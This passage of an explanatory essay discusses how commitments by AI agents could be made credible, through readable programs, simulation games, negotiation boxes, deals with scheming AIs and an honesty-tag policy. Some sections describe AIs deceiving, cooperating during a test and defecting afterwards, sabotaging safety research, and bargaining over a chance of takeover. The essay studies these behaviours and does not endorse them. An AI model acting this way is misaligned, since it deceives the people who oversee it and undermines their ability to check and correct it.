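Soares also doubts that people who understood an AI this well would need to bargain with it, because they could probably use the same knowledge to build one that does what they want unconditionally. Extraction might avoid this objection if a small agent is far easier to understand than a large one. But people would still need evidence that the large agent will do what the small one promises, or some means of forcing it to.

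### How often a "yes" has to be right

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a buyer who trusts the source gains 10 if the source keeps its promise and loses 90 if it doesn't, while walking away is worth 0. Let p be the chance that the source keeps its promise when the extracted agent's answer is "yes". Trusting a "yes" pays if

10p − 90(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > 90%

This requirement applies only to the "yes" answers, so meeting it also depends on how common honest sources are. Suppose extraction identifies both honest and dishonest sources correctly 95% of the time. If 80 of 100 sources are honest, 76 honest sources and one dishonest source get a "yes", so a "yes" is right 99% of the time. If only 20 are honest, 19 honest sources and four dishonest ones get a "yes", so a "yes" is right only 83% of the time. The buyer should then decline the deal, even though the method is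 just as accurate as before.

The source's incentives set a different threshold. Suppose that, once a buyer trusts it, the source earns 10 by being honest and 40 by betraying the buyer. Let q be the chance that extraction reveals the source's true disposition, and suppose that buyers trust only sources that look honest. An honest source earns 10q on average. A dishonest one earns 40(1 − q), because it profits only when extraction gets it wrong. Honesty pays if

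10q > 40(1 − q), which gives q > 80%

If mistakes only made dishonest sources look honest, an honest source would always earn 10 and the threshold would fall to 75%. Either way, the incentive works only if the source can choose to be honest or its developers choose for it. Tests of average fidelity don't measure p or q, because few ordinary messages give the source a chance to profit from betrayal.

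### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when readable programs deal with each other. Their standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who can't see each other's plans end up with 1 point each.

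They can do better if each submits a program that reads the other's source code and then makes the choice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a simple one called CliqueBot:

1. If the other program's code is identical to this program's code, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1 point, because the remaining CliqueBot defects against it. The two CliqueBots therefore form a *program equilibrium*, a set of programs from which no player can gain by switching alone. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

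An extra space in one copy's code would make two CliqueBots defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls early programs of this kind brittle for that reason. A sturdier program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

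Proofs about ordinary programs are much harder to find. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

In all these games, each side reads the program that makes the other side's move. The program for selling the milling machine may be just as readable as CliqueBot, but if the sales model can overrule it, the buyer hasn't read the code that determines the seller's final decision.

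### Language models that write and read strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could play such games. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

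In the next experiment, pairs of agents running the Kimi K2 model wrote Python programs that could read each other's code and played a ten-round match of a game. After each match, the agents saw the opponent's program and the results, then wrote new programs for the next one, for up to ten matches. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour reduces the opponent's score by 2 points. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

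Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a few points to the other two types. After the first match, the programs made much less use of the opponent's code, because the agents had already adapted to earlier matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that cooperate when the opponent cooperates.

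Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over. These results count against the hope that open code alone will eliminate deception, although the experiment used only one model and two games.

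Glass has players publish their strategies in plain English rather than code. In each round, one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with the other player or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. A player values v units at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Taking everything is worth ln 61, or 4.11, to the dictator, while sharing is worth ln 31, or 3.43, to each player. By sharing, the dictator loses 0.68 and the other player gains 3.43, about five times as much.

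Nine strategies played against each other and against themselves, in both roles. The table shows five of them.

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other player would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative players, except overly generous ones | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
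| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

All seven strategies that took account of the other player beat the two that didn't. When Glass had two other language models repeat Claude's 81 decisions, one agreed with Claude on 79 and the other on 78. But the choice of model to read the strategies still matters. When two Mirrors meet, their rule allows both to share or both to take, and Claude picked sharing. Glass attributes this to Claude's reading, since the strategy itself allows either outcome.

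Well-meaning strategies could also clash. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry takes from the coalition for doing this, and the coalition takes from Chivalry in return. Cooperation depends on the payoffs. If players valued every unit equally, sharing would produce no overall gain, and conditional sharing would lose its advantage over selfishness.

Players in this game know each other's strategies for certain because Claude carries out the published text, so nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. Glass notes that, outside the game, people would have to investigate an AI that might be trying to look good to them.

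### Paying to look inside

Investigation costs money, which tempts people to skip it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this with a story in which Alice has $100,000 in savings and a company called Bobble offers an AI to manage them. If Alice trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without further information, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she walks out.

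Suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. If she always ran the simulation, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save money by skipping it. But if she never ran it, Bobble would defect. So in the cooperative equilibrium, both sides choose partly at random.

- Bobble defects 7% of the time. Trusting without checking costs Alice 7% × $100,000 = $7,000 in expected losses, the same as the price of a simulation, so she is indifferent between the two.
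- Alice simulates five times out of six. Defection then earns Bobble $150,000 × 1/6 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperation.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she walked out. But there is also another equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice leaves without simulating him. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble defects less often when simulation costs less, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. At $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time, and Alice still simulates five times out of six.

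An extracted agent might be an easy way to check, but it can be wrong. With these payoffs, even if Alice always checked, Bobble would do better by being honest only if extraction revealed the AI's true disposition more than 86% of the time (150 ÷ 175). Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the AI can't react to being simulated. An AI that recognizes a test could cooperate during the simulation and defect afterwards.

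Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation does not always help both sides. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it benefits only the player who simulates. In another game, it benefits only the player who is simulated, because a visible plan works as a commitment. For example, if a buyer can see that a seller's program will never go below a certain price, the buyer must accept that price or leave. Simulation can hurt both players if they can cooperate only when the simulated player has some privacy.

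### When the other side can randomize

The AI might also base its choice on random numbers that nobody can predict. A simulation then reveals only how likely the AI is to cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can eliminate the benefit of simulating. In its version, Alice considers lending $100,000 to Bob, whose robot makes the decisions. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses the same amount. A simulation costs $2,000.

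Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. Bob could change it to cooperate 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after a simulation. He can continue until trusting it is barely worthwhile for her. If the robot cooperates with probability p, that point is

20p − 100(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 83.3%

At this point, Alice makes no profit on average from trusting the robot, so she can't recover the $2,000 and has no reason to simulate. She is left with the original choice between trusting blindly and walking out, and in the only equilibrium she walks out.

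The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by using a bank that is safer but charges more. Each then gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and if it defects, Alice loses only $25,000 and Bob gains the same amount. She prefers full trust to partial trust if

20p − 100(1 − p) > 10p − 25(1 − p), which gives p > 88.2%

Bob earns more when Alice trusts the robot fully, so he has a reason to keep its rate of cooperation at or above this level. Full trust in such a robot earns Alice about $5,900 on average, which more than covers the cost of a simulation. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob still sometimes submits a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes trusts partially without checking, but both make a profit if simulation is cheap enough.

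This matters for the sales model because its answers are partly random. Even a buyer who knew exactly how often the model keeps its promises would not know what it will do this time, and the manufacturer might set that rate as low as buyers will tolerate. Partial trust, such as paying a deposit instead of the full price, gives the manufacturer a reason to raise the rate.

### Whether the large agent complies

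In an online discussion about contracts between agents, one participant considered whether a large, inscrutable agent could create a small, understandable one and give it some of the large agent's power. They doubted that this would help, because the small agent would be "downstream" of the large one, so deciding whether to accept the small agent's proposals would be just as hard as dealing with the large agent directly.

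Another participant replied that a small computation gives the same result whichever agent runs it and for whatever reason, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever works it out. The large agent's reasons for running a small program determine whether the program has any influence, but they don't change what the program decides in a given situation. The first participant then asked how anyone could know that the "giant messy agent" would follow the contract instead of laughing at those who did. The reply was that each side need only follow the contract itself, and that the contract has to account for the whole range of agents that might or might not follow it. The first participant found this too abstract, and the discussion ended without agreement.

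The reply is right that under the four rules, the program accepts €8,600 whatever the sales model's motives are. But the objection still holds for compliance, because reading the program can't show whether the sales model will ship the machine after the program has accepted the money.

In a related proposal, two large agents follow the decisions of one small program, an adjudicator. Each agent could then understand the adjudicator without understanding the other agent, but would still have to trust the other to obey it.

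An extracted agent has authority only if something binds the source model to the agent's decisions, and different terms of a single sale may need different ways of binding it.

| Term of the sale | Who has to act after the program agrees | What could make the agreement binding |
|---|---|---|
| A price of €8,600 | The ordering system | The program controls the ordering system, and the sales model can't change an order |
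| Delivery within two weeks | The sales model | A third party holds the payment until the machine arrives |
| Honest answers about faults for a year | The sales model | A contract makes the manufacturer pay for any answer that proves false |

The first tie is the strongest, because the sales model doesn't have to cooperate. The second gives the manufacturer a reason to make sure the model delivers, and it works even if nobody understands the model. The third is the weakest, since a buyer may never discover a false answer. Soares raises a similar difficulty about powerful AIs. People would have to check that a commitment binds the AI's whole mind and that no hidden part will later overwrite it.

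### Delegates in a sealed negotiation

Bargaining through a readable program also reveals the program's limits to the other side. Rule 2 shows every buyer that the program will accept €8,500, so nobody who has read it will offer more. One remedy is to let a trusted third party inspect the program and confirm that it is honest, without revealing its limits.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, applies a similar idea to much higher stakes. In its example, an AI has a 20% chance of taking over the world but would prefer a deal that gives it 20% of the resources and leaves people the other 80%. To bargain, the AI has to reveal that it is misaligned and describe what it could do. The developers may have to reveal their defences to show that the AI's real chance is only 5% and that it should get less. Either side could then end the negotiation and use what it had learned.

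The proposed solution is a "negotiation box", in which each side creates an AI delegate that it trusts to represent it. The delegates negotiate in a secure environment and announce only the result, after which the box is destroyed and their memories are wiped. One acknowledged weakness is that even the result can leak information, because the size of a concession hints at how weak a side's position was. The AI also needs to know that the box is not a trap for exposing misaligned models. A developer could publish a promise never to set such a trap, and a long record of keeping it would be some evidence that the box is real.

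Nothing in the box makes either side carry out the deal, so the proposal relies on contracts, payments held by third parties, a record of kept promises, and digital signatures that tie an organization to its commitments. According to the proposal, any one of these would probably not be enough on its own when the stakes are high.

Binding commitments can also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource. The successors can't both get 60%, and if each AI learns of the other's commitment too late, neither successor can back down. The same could happen with the milling machine. Suppose it is worth €8,500 to the manufacturer and €9,500 to a buyer. If the manufacturer's program can't accept less than €9,200 and the buyer's program can't offer more than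 €8,800, there will be no sale, although any price between €8,500 and €9,500 would benefit both.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's preferred remedy is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could make the same demands as before but agree that, if talks fail, they will accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't need to agree on what is fair. But each may worry that the other will demand more once failure does less harm, and the centre considers it partly an open question when agents would accept such arrangements.

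### Deals with AIs and honesty towards them

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a deal for AIs that scheme against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. The AI would stop sabotaging safety research, show how it could deceive its developers, and report the security weaknesses it knows about. In return, the developers would give money to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. Once people had checked part of its work, the AI could spend some of the money on anything harmless. Most of it would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the deal.

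It is uncertain what would bind the developers to a deal, because an AI isn't a legal person and can't sue for breach of contract. A foundation with trustees could make contracts on the AI's behalf. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company. Redwood Research admits that it may be hard to bind the trustees legally, so it also recommends choosing people who care about the task. A larger payment could make up for some of the AI's doubts, but an implausibly large offer might look like a trick.

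The AI's main reason to keep its side of the deal is that it would lose its payment if people later found that it had cheated. The payment is worth something only if people are still in control, so the deal also gives the AI a reason to keep them in control. The deal might still fail because an AI that agrees to it in one conversation will normally know nothing about it in the next, where it may also behave like a different character. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or, preferably, training the AI on documents about it. The buyer of a milling machine faces a similar problem if one copy of the sales model agrees to free repairs and another copy handles the complaint.

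AIs also have good reason to doubt any offer, since developers often test them with invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that a company promise not to deceive its AIs with any statement placed between a pair of special markers, called honesty tags. The promise would have two exceptions. Training text from outside sources could contain the tags next to false statements. The company could also test a model with false tagged statements if that model had to withstand every possible input, but only after training it not to trust the tags.

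Under the draft, only designated staff could use the tags, and filters would remove them from other people's messages. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The company would also promise not to make false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy, with a similar exception for tests. It would keep the weights of every model it deployed so that it could later compensate the models for harm, but it would only state an intention to do so.

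These measures would make lying riskier for the company, but no outsider could force it to comply. Forethought points out that no law protects AIs from fraud, and its draft policy leaves open how firm each commitment is and how the company could change the policy. The AI would have to judge the policy from information that the company had largely selected. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to fake, and the draft would forbid the company from removing reports of its violations from the training data.
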